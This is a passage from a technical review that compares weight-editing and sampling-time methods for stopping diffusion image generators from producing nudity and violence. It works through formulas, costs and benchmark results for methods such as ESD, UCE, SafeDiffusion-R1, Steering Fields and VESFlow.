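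A yes-or-no verdict also treats a mildly suggestive image and an extremely explicit one alike. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises NudeNet and Q16 for this and argues that evaluations should include more detailed feedback. RevGen partly addresses this with 10,000 prompts that have severity levels for pornography and gore, so a tester can check whether steering removes the worst images or only the borderline ones.

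Both of these broader tests use vision-language models as judges, so an operator who steers with a model from one family, such as Qwen, should choose a judge from another.

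## Outside steering compared with changing the weights

Outside steering has to be run for every image and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Safety training changes the weights once, after which ordinary sampling produces fewer unsafe images. The two approaches now overlap, because CLIP can also provide the training signal for changing the weights.

### Fine-tuning towards a prediction with the concept subtracted

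A developer can remove unsafe pictures from the training data and retrain the generator, but this takes a lot of computing time and is only partly effective. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of version 2.0's images, compared with 796 of version 1.4's.

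Their cheaper alternative, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), fine-tunes an existing generator and needs only a short description of the concept, $c$. It uses a frozen copy of the generator, with weights $\theta^*$, and a copy in training, with weights $\theta$. Each update runs as follows:

1. The copy in training partly denoises an image with the concept as its prompt.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this image twice, once with the concept and once with a blank prompt.
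3. The program combines the two predictions into a training target, where $\eta$ sets the strength:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

4. The program adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared error between $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)$ and this target.

Suppose the frozen copy predicts a noise value of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.8 with it. With $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.2, as far below the unprompted prediction as 0.8 is above it. Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the reversal. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the original generator's guided prediction is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.75. If fine-tuning leaves the unprompted prediction at 0.5, the fine-tuned generator's guided prediction is 0.5 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −1.75. Raising the guidance strength to get the forbidden content therefore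 pushes the image further away from it.

Gandikota and colleagues derive the target by dividing the generator's distribution by a power of $p(c \mid x)$, the same form that Tan and colleagues start from. It has the same weakness, in that the subtraction has little effect once a half-denoised image clearly shows the concept, because the prompt then adds little information and the two predictions nearly agree.

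This may be one reason nudity is hard to remove completely. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) argues that subtraction is a poor training target for such a common concept, because several methods that subtract it during sampling also reduced nudity only partly.

The effects of fine-tuning also depend on which layers are changed. ESD-x fine-tunes only the *cross-attention* layers, which feed the prompt into the generator. It can remove Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him, with little effect on other artists' styles. But nudity often appears in images whose prompts do not mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues remove it with ESD-u, which fine-tunes the other layers instead. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that ESD-u can significantly degrade the remaining concepts, while ESD-x largely preserves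 them.

Training takes 1,000 updates with one image each, a tiny fraction of the work of retraining on filtered data.

### Solving for the new weights directly

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the cross-attention layers without any training steps. In these layers, one matrix turns each prompt vector into a *key*, which determines where in the image a word has an effect. Another turns it into a *value*, which determines what the word contributes there. According to *PIU* (2026), UCE applies the same kind of update to both matrices.

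The developer supplies a set $E$ of forbidden concepts, a harmless guide concept $c^*$ for each of them, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. If $W_0$ is the original matrix, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{c\in E}\lVert Wc-W_0c^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c\in P}\lVert Wc-W_0c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$$

The first sum makes each forbidden concept act like its guide, and the second keeps the preserved concepts as they were. The last term limits the overall change and, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out, guarantees that the matrix inverse in the solution exists:

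$$W=\Bigl(\sum_{c\in E}W_0c^*c^{\top}+\sum_{c\in P}W_0cc^{\top}+\lambda W_0\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{c\in E}cc^{\top}+\sum_{c\in P}cc^{\top}+\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The simplest case has one forbidden vector $c$ of length 1 and nothing to preserve. The effect on any other prompt vector $d$ is then

$$Wd = W_0d+\frac{c\cdot d}{1+\lambda}\;W_0\,(c^*-c)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the forbidden vector moves two thirds of the way to its guide. A harmless vector of length 1 whose cosine with $c$ is 0.6 receives 60% of that change, and a vector at right angles to $c$ does not change. UCE can therefore disturb harmless words that resemble the forbidden one, and it misses prompts that produce the forbidden content through unrelated words.

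The preserved concepts reduce the damage to related words and let developers edit several concepts with less interference. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that without them UCE becomes TIME, an earlier method that limits changes equally in all directions. But someone has to choose what to preserve, and UCE's developers used ChatGPT for this.

Closed-form editing can handle long lists of concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that MACE, which combines a closed-form solution with some training for each concept, removes up to 100 concepts, and that EMCID supports more than 1,000 simultaneous edits. CURE, the weight-editing method in Tan and colleagues' red-team comparison, needs no outside dataset.

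### Training with a reward from CLIP

ESD and UCE rely on the generator's own associations with a word. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an outside model, HPSv2, a version of CLIP adapted to predict which images people prefer. HPSv2 scores the generator's finished images, and training makes the generator more likely to produce images that score highly.

#### The reward

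The usual reward, the cosine between an image and its prompt, would encourage nudity whenever the prompt asked for it. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by changing the text vector before they compare it with the image. They take the average vector of five safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", subtract the average vector of three unsafe phrases, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a safety direction $v$. For an image vector $u$ and a prompt vector $q$, both of length 1, the reward is

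$$r = u\cdot\frac{q+\alpha v}{\lVert q+\alpha v\rVert}, \qquad \alpha=0.5$$

The program changes the prompt vector this way only if the vector's dot product with $v$ is negative, which marks the prompt as unsafe. The generator still receives the original prompt.

For a given prompt, the denominator is the same for every image, so the ranking depends on $u\cdot q + 0.5\,u\cdot v$. Suppose a nude image matches the prompt at 0.30 and the safety direction at −0.10, while a clothed image matches them at 0.24 and 0.05. The totals are 0.25 and 0.265, so the clothed image ranks higher. Like Tan and colleagues' harm score, the second term compares an image with both safe and unsafe phrases. The first term still raises an image's score for following the prompt, which helps to keep the rest of the scene but also raises the score somewhat for showing the forbidden part.

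#### The training

The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares images made from the same prompt, 16 per prompt in the main experiments. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For four images with rewards of 0.10, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.22, the results are about −1.18, −0.78, 0.78 and 1.18. Training then makes the denoising steps that produced the last two images more probable and those that produced the first two less probable. Sampling has to add fresh noise at each step, because a deterministic step has no probability to adjust.

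The program needs only the reward's value, not the outside model's gradient, so even a model that returns only text can contribute. In one variant, Kumar and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty whenever a vision-language model classified an image as matching a forbidden description.

They trained on about 1,900 nudity prompts and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about counting, positions and colours. A full run took about 72 GPU-hours. Training changed only small matrices added to the attention layers. These matrices contain about 2.4 million values, compared with 860 million in the network itself.

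#### The results

On the I2P prompts, the trained generator's images showed far fewer exposed body parts than those from the older methods. The table also gives a narrower count because NudeNet's total includes feet, bellies and armpits, which make up more than half of the detections for unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Method | Breasts, genitals and buttocks | All body parts | Inappropriate (Q16) |
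|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 304 | 646 | 48.9% |
| ESD-x | 145 | 312 | 36.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 72 | 212 | 33.7% |
| UCE | 62 | 182 | 31.3% |
| ESD-u | 33 | 121 | 32.8% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 4 | 31 | 18.1% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe phrases only | 3 | 15 | 33.4% |

The paper's abstract combines the best figures from two different generators, 15 detections from one and 18.07% inappropriate images from the other. The main version achieves the 18.07% but has 31 detections, while the version with 15 detections leaves about a third of the images inappropriate.

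Still, the improvement extended beyond nudity, the only subject of the unsafe training prompts. Q16 flagged 17.3% of images from violent prompts, down from 46.3%. Q16 and the reward both use CLIP embeddings, however, so they may share errors. The comparison with older methods is also uncertain, because two erasure methods in the full table have more detections (906 and 838) than the unmodified generator. This suggests that the rows come from different set-ups.

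On harmless COCO captions, FID rose from 37.35 to 52.28, compared with 40.73 for ESD and 37.41 for UCE. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to training on generated images instead of photographs. That is plausible, but it means the generator's ordinary output has changed. Agreement with the captions barely fell, from 0.313 to 0.311.

Accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. Most of this gain probably comes from the harmless training prompts, which resemble the test. Training on nudity prompts alone gave an accuracy of 44.1%.

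The results depended heavily on the choice of reward. When Kumar and colleagues penalised only similarity to the unsafe prompts, the average NudeNet score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but the images lost their structure and FID rose from 90.9 to 167.5. The generator had learned to produce pictures that matched no prompt. The safety-direction reward lowered the NudeNet score to 0.002, with an FID of 98.5. The choice of phrases also mattered, as a larger set of safe phrases written by ChatGPT reduced GenEval accuracy to 10.8%.

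Kumar and colleagues did not use the red-team prompt sets that Tan and colleagues used to test outside steering, so it is unclear which approach resists attacks better.

### Steering by the generator's own idea of the concept

Some methods fall between outside steering and weight changes. They alter sampling but take their safety signal from the generator or its text encoder, and they need no outside model or training.

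Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) works like a negative prompt whose strength varies during sampling. *SAFREE* edits the prompt instead. It represents unsafe phrases as a set of directions in the text encoder's vector space and removes the components along those directions from the prompt's word vectors. It separately weakens image features that come from the unsafe prompt.

#### Steering Fields

Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, apply a similar idea to flow-matching generators. At each step, the generator predicts three velocities: $v_{\text{src}}$ for the user's prompt, $v_{\text{away}}$ for the forbidden concept and $v_{\text{tar}}$ for a safe replacement. The sampler uses the velocity $v$ that minimises

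$$\lVert v-v_{\text{src}}\rVert^2+\mu\lVert v-v_{\text{tar}}\rVert^2-\lambda\lVert v-v_{\text{away}}\rVert^2$$

which is

$$v^*=\frac{v_{\text{src}}+\mu\,v_{\text{tar}}-\lambda\,v_{\text{away}}}{1+\mu-\lambda}$$

For the generator FLUX, both strengths are 0.3, so the formula reduces to $v_{\text{src}}+0.3\,(v_{\text{tar}}-v_{\text{away}})$. The sampler takes the prediction for the user's prompt and adds 30% of the difference between the predictions for "clothed" and "nude".

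Facchiano and colleagues define these two concepts with 50 pairs of prompts, each describing the same scene with people clothed and unclothed. The pairs include shirtless men and men in shirts, so the method also steers away from bare male chests, which many operators would allow.

Steering Fields recomputes the difference at every step, which works better than adding a fixed vector to the generator's internal activations. The best fixed vector tested reduced NudeNet's detection rate on Ring-A-Bell to 41.8%, compared with 37.3% for Steering Fields, and changed harmless images more.

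The main test compares Steering Fields with three methods that change FLUX's weights. EraseAnything is an erasure method for the same type of generator. *VQAScore* is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" to a question about the image. For unsafe prompts, the question is whether the image shows nudity, so a lower score is better. For harmless prompts, it is whether the image shows what the prompt describes, so a higher score is better.

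| Method | NudeNet, Ring-A-Bell | NudeNet, P4D | Nudity VQAScore, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity VQAScore, P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, unmodified | 70.7% | 55.7% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| UCE | 72.3% | 56.1% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| ESD | 41.9% | 31.0% | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| EraseAnything | 63.0% | 38.9% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Steering Fields | 37.3% | 24.4% | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The next table gives the results for 1,000 harmless COCO captions.

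| Method | CLIP score | VQAScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, unmodified | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| UCE | 0.31 | 0.89 | 38.31 |
| ESD | 0.30 | 0.86 | 47.62 |
| EraseAnything | 0.31 | 0.88 | 28.54 |
| Steering Fields | 0.31 | 0.89 | 34.16 |

Steering Fields has the lowest rate of detected nudity on both prompt sets. Its lead over ESD on Ring-A-Bell is only 4.6 percentage points, but that exceeds the variation between the 64 random seeds. More than a third of its Ring-A-Bell images still contain detected nudity, so none of the four methods would be enough by itself against such prompts.

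UCE did not reduce NudeNet detections. One likely reason is that FLUX processes the prompt and image together instead of feeding the prompt in through separate cross-attention layers. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as applicable to architectures with linear cross-attention projections.

Unmodified FLUX has an FID of zero, which implies that the reference images were FLUX's own. The FID column therefore measures how much each method changed FLUX's images rather than how realistic they are. Steering Fields has no threshold and adds the same kind of correction to every image, so it changed the images noticeably, even though its CLIP score and VQAScore match those of unmodified FLUX.

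On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Steering Fields reduced NudeNet's nudity detection rate on Ring-A-Bell from 47.3% to 29.0%, compared with 36.1% for SAFREE. On FLUX, it reduced the share of violence prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt that produced unsafe images from 80% to 55%, but the CLIP score on harmless prompts also fell from 0.31 to 0.28.

The method needs no training, but it does need tuning, and Facchiano and colleagues generated more than 80,000 images to choose the two strengths. They did not compare the method with outside steering by CLIP or a vision-language model.

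### Where the knowledge of harm sits

ESD can only subtract what the generator associates with the forbidden words. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues argue that this removes a concept reliably only if the generator connects every visual feature of the concept with its description. The same objection applies to SLD and Steering Fields. If a generator draws nudity in the style of old paintings but does not associate it with the word "nudity", subtracting the prediction for that word may leave such paintings unchanged. An outside model could still recognise the nudity.

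The generator was trained on images at every noise level, so its own predictions are usable for steering even early in denoising, when CLIP receives only a blurred estimate of the image. Subtracting one of these predictions from another is also less likely than steering with CLIP to produce adversarial patterns.

SafeDiffusion-R1 partly avoids both problems. CLIP scores finished images instead of blurred estimates, and the generator doesn't need to have already learned what the forbidden words mean. But over thousands of updates, training can still lead the generator to exploit CLIP's errors.

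### Adding a concept later

Outside steering can take on a new concept without any training, by adding a phrase to the list or extending the question. Some weight-editing methods are also quick to update. In its tests of successive edits, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 200 training updates per added concept for ESD and one exact solution for UCE. A bigger problem than speed is that a new edit can undo an earlier one or damage an unrelated concept. A method in the same tests that adds protection against this interference needs up to 2,000 updates per request.

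Tan and colleagues cite this interference as a main reason to prefer outside steering, because the word list can grow while both models stay fixed. The advantage is greatest when requests arrive one by one. If the list is known in advance and rarely changes, a developer can make all the edits together and test the result once.

Removing a concept from the list is also easier with outside steering. A hospital that allows medical nudity and a school that blocks it could use the same generator with different lists. With weight-level training, each would need its own weights.

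### Effects on harmless images

Changing the weights can affect every image the model generates, including those that were never at risk of being unsafe, whereas an outside method with a threshold changes only the images it flags.

Outside steering does not always preserve harmless images better than changing the weights does. CLIP steering on Stable Diffusion v1.4 raised FID by 0.23. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, UCE raised it by 0.06, ESD by 3.38 and SafeDiffusion-R1 by 14.93. The tests used different numbers of captions, so small differences between their results mean little, but UCE's result shows that a weight edit can leave ordinary images almost unharmed. UCE also left far more nudity than SafeDiffusion-R1 did, possibly because it changed the model so little.

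Errors are also easier to find with outside steering than with fine-tuning. If an outside model wrongly flags a picture of surgery, the correction appears in the log. Fine-tuning can make the generator worse at depicting surgery without any log entry marking the affected images, so the developer has to discover the loss by testing prompts that reveal it.

### Cost per image and cost of training

Outside steering adds computation to every image. Tan and colleagues measured running times for Stable Diffusion v1.4 on one graphics card, but for the two methods that use reference images, they estimated the times by scaling those from another paper.

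| Method | Seconds per image | Extra GPU-hours per million images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.01 | – |
| Safe Denoiser | 4.04 | 8 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 4.06 | 14 |
| *SAFREE* | 5.32 | 364 |
| Steering with CLIP | 6.70 | 747 |
| Steering with a vision-language model | 10.32 | 1,753 |

Steering adds time to every image, while a generator with edited weights runs as fast as one without steering. SafeDiffusion-R1 took 72 GPU-hours to train, which equals the time that steering adds over about 96,000 images with CLIP, or 41,000 with a vision-language model. This comparison is rough because the two projects used different hardware. ESD would make up its training time after far fewer images. If each of its 1,000 updates took as long as generating one image, training would take a little over an hour, or the time that CLIP steering adds over about 1,500 images.

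A large service would pass these numbers quickly. For a small project that generates a few thousand images, outside steering may take less compute than SafeDiffusion-R1's training, and it needs no training prompts. But it takes more memory, because every machine that steers must hold both Stable Diffusion v1.4's denoising network and the vision-language model, which has 8 billion parameters, about nine times as many.

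These figures don't include testing, which is required after any change to the weights, the word list or the outside model. With either approach, frequent changes can make testing more expensive than the computation.

### Inspection by a third party

A regulator who supplies the outside classifier, as Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest, does not need the company's weights. An inspector could read the list of forbidden concepts and the threshold, and check the log to see when the sampler made corrections. However, the inspector should use a different classifier to judge the finished images.

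The phrases used to define a weight edit can also be public. Kumar and colleagues, for example, publish the short lists that define their safety direction. But an inspector cannot tell from the finished weights how well training followed those phrases, and has to test the images the model generates.

Weights are easier to identify, however. A developer can publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file, and anyone can use it to confirm that they have the weights an inspector tested. Because a checksum cannot show that a company's servers run the steering code for every request, the inspector would need to access the servers or regularly test the live service.

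### When the weights are public

The strongest argument for changing the weights is that anyone who downloads a generator can leave out the steering code, whether for an outside method, SLD, *SAFREE* or Steering Fields. Gandikota and colleagues go too far in claiming that their method removes a concept permanently and that even users with access to the weights cannot circumvent it. Researchers have since recovered concepts from generators that had supposedly lost them. Erasing a concept still makes misuse harder for someone who only downloads the generator and types a prompt.

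Changing a model's weights makes its protection harder to bypass than outside steering only if the original weights are not already in circulation. A user who has the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 can keep using it after a safer version is released. The developer also has to build the change into the released weights. If SafeDiffusion-R1's additional matrices came as a separate file, a user could leave them out as easily as a steering program.

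For a company that never releases its weights, the choice depends more on cost, side effects and how often the list of forbidden concepts changes.

### Using both

A developer could fine-tune the generator against the most serious and stable categories of harm, then use an outside model to steer it away from new or local ones. If the fine-tuned generator produces unsafe content less often, the sampler needs fewer and smaller corrections, which should also reduce damage to the images. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues recommend using more than one approach, but neither they nor Tan and colleagues tested outside steering on a generator with edited weights.

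The benefit of combining outside steering with weight changes depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose each method alone lets through 15% of attacks. If the failures were independent, about 2% would get past both, but if the same prompts defeated both methods, the rate would stay at 15%. The failures are likely to overlap more when CLIP is used for both the training reward and the steering than when the two signals are unrelated. A developer who trains with CLIP might therefore steer with a vision-language model from another family.

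#### Training on corrected trajectories

The generator could also learn to make the corrections itself. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues propose fine-tuning it to follow the corrected direction, so that users could no longer turn the correction off. Tan and colleagues suggest using the outside model's feedback to select training data or supervise fine-tuning, which would remove the extra computation for each image. Both groups leave this to future work.

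The safe-for-work correction translates directly into a training target. Shifting the clean estimate by $-\gamma\nabla\log s$ is equivalent to changing the noise prediction to

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)+\gamma\sqrt{\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}}\;\nabla_{\hat z_0}\log s\bigl(D(\hat z_0)\bigr)$$

As in ESD, a frozen copy of the generator would supply $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ while a second copy learned to match the target. But CLIP would supply the safety signal, which in ESD comes from the generator itself. When the score is below the threshold, the target would be the original prediction, so training on harmless prompts would teach the second copy to keep its predictions for them unchanged.

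A plain squared error on the noise target would concentrate training on the late steps, when the layout is already fixed. This is because shifting the clean estimate by 0.3 changes the noise target by only 0.03 at a signal level of 0.01, but by 0.9 at a signal level of 0.9. Measuring the error in the clean estimate instead would give the same shift equal weight at every step.

The other risk is that the generator would learn adversarial corrections during training and might repeat them in many images, whereas such a correction during sampling spoils only one. The developer could reduce this risk by steering many images and training only on the trajectories whose finished images pass an independent detector and a human check of a sample.

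## Using the method on flow-matching and few-step generators

Most tests of outside steering used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a closely related model, with about 50 denoising steps. Many newer generators use flow matching, and some finish an image in four steps or fewer. Adapting the correction to flow matching requires only small changes to the formulas, but a generator with very few steps leaves few opportunities to apply it.

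### Where the correction enters

In flow matching, $t$ runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise, and the mixture is a straight line between the two:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Along this line the latent changes at the constant rate $\epsilon - z_0$. The network predicts this rate, the velocity $v$, and the sampler follows it backwards from noise to image. The prediction gives both a clean estimate and a noise estimate:

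$$\hat z_0 = z_t - t\,v, \qquad \hat\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)\,v$$

An ordinary step to a lower noise level $t'$ is $z_{t'} = z_t - (t-t')\,v$.

Suppose a latent value is 0.9 at $t = 0.8$ and the predicted velocity is 0.5. The clean estimate is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the noise estimate is 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0. A step to $t' = 0.6$ gives 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. Mixing the two estimates at the new noise level gives the same value, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.8.

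A correction like the safe-for-work sampler's changes the clean estimate before this mixing. If it lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.2, the next state is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.68.

Tan and colleagues' algorithm corrects the state after the ordinary step. It computes the clean estimate as $z_{t'} - t'v$ and holds $v$ constant, so the gradient with respect to the new state equals the gradient with respect to the clean estimate. With a log-odds gradient of 0.02 and a multiplier of 9, the correction lowers the state by 0.18, to 0.62, not counting the random noise the algorithm adds.

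In a noise-predicting generator, the same algorithm divides the gradient by the weight of the clean latent in the mixture. At a weight of 0.4, the state would fall by 0.45 instead of 0.18, and at a weight of 0.1 it would fall by 1.8. Flow matching does not amplify early corrections in this way, so a strength tuned on one kind of generator may not suit the other. Tan and colleagues used $\lambda = 10$ for both.

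### Results on Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5

Tan and colleagues tested CLIP steering on two flow-matching generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, with 50 steps. The table gives attack success rates measured with NudeNet. It also gives FID and CLIP score (multiplied by 100) on 30,000 harmless COCO captions. They copied the *SAFREE* figures from the *SAFREE* paper.

| Generator and method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | FID | CLIP score |
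|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, unmodified | 70.1% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 57.0% | 29.04 | 32.01 |
| With *SAFREE* | 27.1% | 43.0% | 16.5% | 30.2% | – | 31.55 |
| With CLIP steering | 22.4% | 21.5% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 56.26 | 31.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, unmodified | 58.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 45.8% | 25.60 | 32.15 |
| With CLIP steering | 8.2% | 12.7% | 4.2% | 9.9% | 35.28 | 31.53 |

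Steering blocked about two thirds of otherwise successful P4D and Ring-A-Bell attacks on Stable Diffusion 3 and more than four fifths on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with nearly nine tenths on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Tan and colleagues describe the FID for harmless images on Stable Diffusion 3 as "slightly degraded", but it nearly doubled. FID is a squared distance, so the distance itself grew by about 39%, which is still a large change for captions that contain nothing to suppress. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same CLIP model raised FID by only 0.23.

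The algorithm changes an image only when the harm probability exceeds 0.5, so the increase must come from harmless images that CLIP flagged. Tan and colleagues do not report how many it flagged, so the sampler may have changed a large share of the images moderately or ruined a smaller share. The CLIP score fell by only 0.75, which suggests that most images still matched their captions and that the damage was mainly to their appearance. Without human ratings or a count of the corrected images, we cannot tell whether users would notice a fine texture, distorted objects or something else.

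Flow matching alone does not explain the damage to Stable Diffusion 3, because FID rose much less on version 3.5 with the same settings. Operators using Stable Diffusion 3 should therefore check how often harmless captions trigger a correction before reducing the correction's strength.

### Why a few steps leave little room

*Distillation* trains a student generator to reproduce in one to four steps what its teacher does in many. With four steps, the outside model receives only four estimates of the clean image, and the first comes from pure noise. In Tan and colleagues' algorithm, the last correction changes the finished latent directly, so the generator has no steps left to repair any damage.

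With fewer steps, each correction must also be larger. Suppose, as earlier, that a circle represents the surface of realistic images and each correction is a step along a tangent. If the circle has radius 1 and the corrections total 1 in length, fifty steps of 0.02 end 0.01 outside the circle, whereas four steps of 0.25 end 0.118 outside it, about twelve times as far. This comparison leaves out the generator's pull back toward the surface, which has many more chances to act over 50 steps.

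Settings chosen for sampling with many steps can stop working entirely when there are only a few. Safety-Guided Flow normally applies its correction only during the first fifth of sampling. Choi and Yoon (2026) point out in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* that a four-step sampler therefore gets no correction.

Fresh noise is another problem, because a short run has few steps left to remove it. Choi and Yoon tested three versions of Safety-Guided Flow on an eight-step generator. Without steering, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell was 64.6%. It rose to 81.0% with the noisiest version and 72.2% with a less noisy one, and fell to 60.8% with no added noise. On MMA-Diffusion, the noisy versions did slightly better than the noise-free one, so added noise does not always hurt. But the Ring-A-Bell result is a reason to test Tan and colleagues' algorithm without its random noise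 on a fast generator.

### Steering by editing the velocity

Choi and Yoon designed a method called VESFlow for short runs. It aims for the velocity that the generator would have if it averaged only over safe images. In flow matching, velocity and score are related by

$$v = -\frac{1}{1-t}\,z_t - \frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla\log p(z_t)$$

Restricting the density to safe outcomes changes only the last term. By Bayes' rule, the difference is $-\frac{t}{1-t}\nabla\log P(\text{safe}\mid z_t)$. The sampler approximates the probability of harm by the outside model's harm probability $g$ for the clean estimate, which gives

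$$\Delta v = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\hat z_0)}{1-g(\hat z_0)}$$

The method then replaces $v$ with $v + \lambda\,\Delta v$. The second fraction equals $g$ times the gradient of the log-odds, the same harm-weighted gradient that Tan and colleagues use. Choi and Yoon acknowledge that scoring the clean estimate can be inaccurate when the outside model is strongly nonlinear.

Velocity editing and trajectory correction, which Choi and Yoon contrast, use the same arithmetic. Raising the velocity by $\Delta v$ during a step of length $t-t'$ lowers the next state by $(t-t')\,\Delta v$. In practice, they differ in strength because the correction from a velocity edit grows with the length of the step, while the algorithm of Tan and colleagues applies a fixed strength per step. Cutting 50 steps to 4 would therefore reduce that algorithm's total correction to 8% of its original size if the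 gradients stayed the same.

#### The first step does most of the work

The factor $t/(1-t)$ is 1 halfway through sampling, 3 at $t = 0.75$ and infinite at $t = 1$, where sampling starts. Choi and Yoon therefore cap it. With their caps and equally spaced steps, the first step would supply about four fifths of the total correction if the gradients were equal at every step.

In experiments on an eight-step version of FLUX, removing the correction at the first step raised the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 26.6% to 58.2%. On a four-step generator, a looser cap lowered the rate from 15.2% to 6.3%. The method is therefore sensitive to a setting that the theory does not determine.

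The four-step generator uses MeanFlow, which predicts the average velocity over a whole step. Choi and Yoon compute the correction at the start of each step and apply it to the whole step, assuming that it changes slowly. But the factor alone falls from 3 to 1 between $t = 0.75$ and $t = 0.5$.

#### Results against nudity and violence

For nudity, Choi and Yoon used LAION's CLIP-based detector as the outside model and checked the results with NudeNet. For violence, they trained a small classifier and checked the results with Q16. They compared VESFlow with several methods from earlier sections, of which only Na and colleagues' embedding guidance also uses an outside model's gradient. They also compared it with DVE, which uses the generator's own predictions to steer towards a replacement such as "dressed".

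| Method | What it changes | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell (8 / 4 steps) | Nudity, MMA-Diffusion (8 / 4 steps) | Violence, Ring-A-Bell (8 / 4 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 64.6% / 70.9% | 66.5% / 41.7% | 82.4% / 80.8% |
| VESFlow | Sampling, outside model | 26.6% / 15.2% | 5.2% / 7.5% | 42.8% / 49.6% |
| Embedding guidance | Sampling, outside model | 65.8% / 67.1% | 67.5% / 40.3% | 48.8% / 76.0% |
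| Safety-Guided Flow | Sampling, reference images | 72.2% / 65.8% | 63.2% / 33.0% | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| DVE | Sampling, generator's predictions | 29.1% / 57.0% | 18.5% / 33.1% | 17.6% / 68.8% |
| ESD | Weights | 59.5% / 67.1% | 37.0% / 28.7% | 35.2% / 48.4% |
| EraseAnything | Weights | 60.8% / 57.0% | 66.0% / 25.0% | 82.4% / 46.0% |

VESFlow had the lowest nudity rates with both generators. Its 15.2% rate on Ring-A-Bell has a 95% interval of about 9% to 25% because there were only 79 prompts, but most other methods are far above that range. For violence, ESD and DVE did better than VESFlow with eight steps, although DVE sometimes replaced the whole scene. With four steps, VESFlow, ESD and EraseAnything had similar rates.

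Embedding guidance hardly reduced nudity, partly because it makes no change when its detector finds nothing in the estimate of the clean image. But it reduced violence substantially with eight steps, so older methods of outside steering can work on short runs. Choi and Yoon tuned the competing methods themselves and reported settings that preserved image quality. They ran some of these methods with a generator or text encoder that the methods were not designed for.

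The published FID for VESFlow is 62.07, almost unchanged from 62.31 for the unmodified eight-step generator, mainly because a filter compares each prompt with a list of unsafe words and skips the correction if no word is close enough. Without the filter, FID was 63.63, still a small change, and tripling the strength raised it to 67.47. The filter also saves time. Over 20 prompts, an image took an average of 0.95 seconds without steering, 2.16 with steering, and 0.96 with steering and the filter. But the filter can miss attacks. Raising its threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 26.6% to 54.4%.

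If a generator takes too few steps for steering, an operator can repair the finished image instead. *SafeEditor* (2025) uses a multimodal model to edit an unsafe image repeatedly until it meets the safety requirements. This works with any number of denoising steps, but each round of editing adds time.

### Distilled generators and weight-level erasure

Fast generators may also need more protection than their slower teachers. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) used 1,000 sexually explicit prompts to generate five images per prompt from each of two teachers and their four-step students. NudeNet flagged 24.3% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 32.3% from its student, Turbo. The rates were 25.6% for FLUX Dev and 32.8% for a student that Ziv and Sharif trained themselves.

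Another fast generator, FLUX Schnell, had a rate of 23.5%, slightly below FLUX Dev. Schnell's developer has not disclosed which teacher it came from, so this result neither supports nor refutes the pattern.

Taking fewer steps with the same generator had a smaller effect. Cutting FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16 raised the rate from 25.6% to 28.1%, but cutting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 28 to 16 raised it only from 24.3% to 24.9%, a difference too small to mean much.

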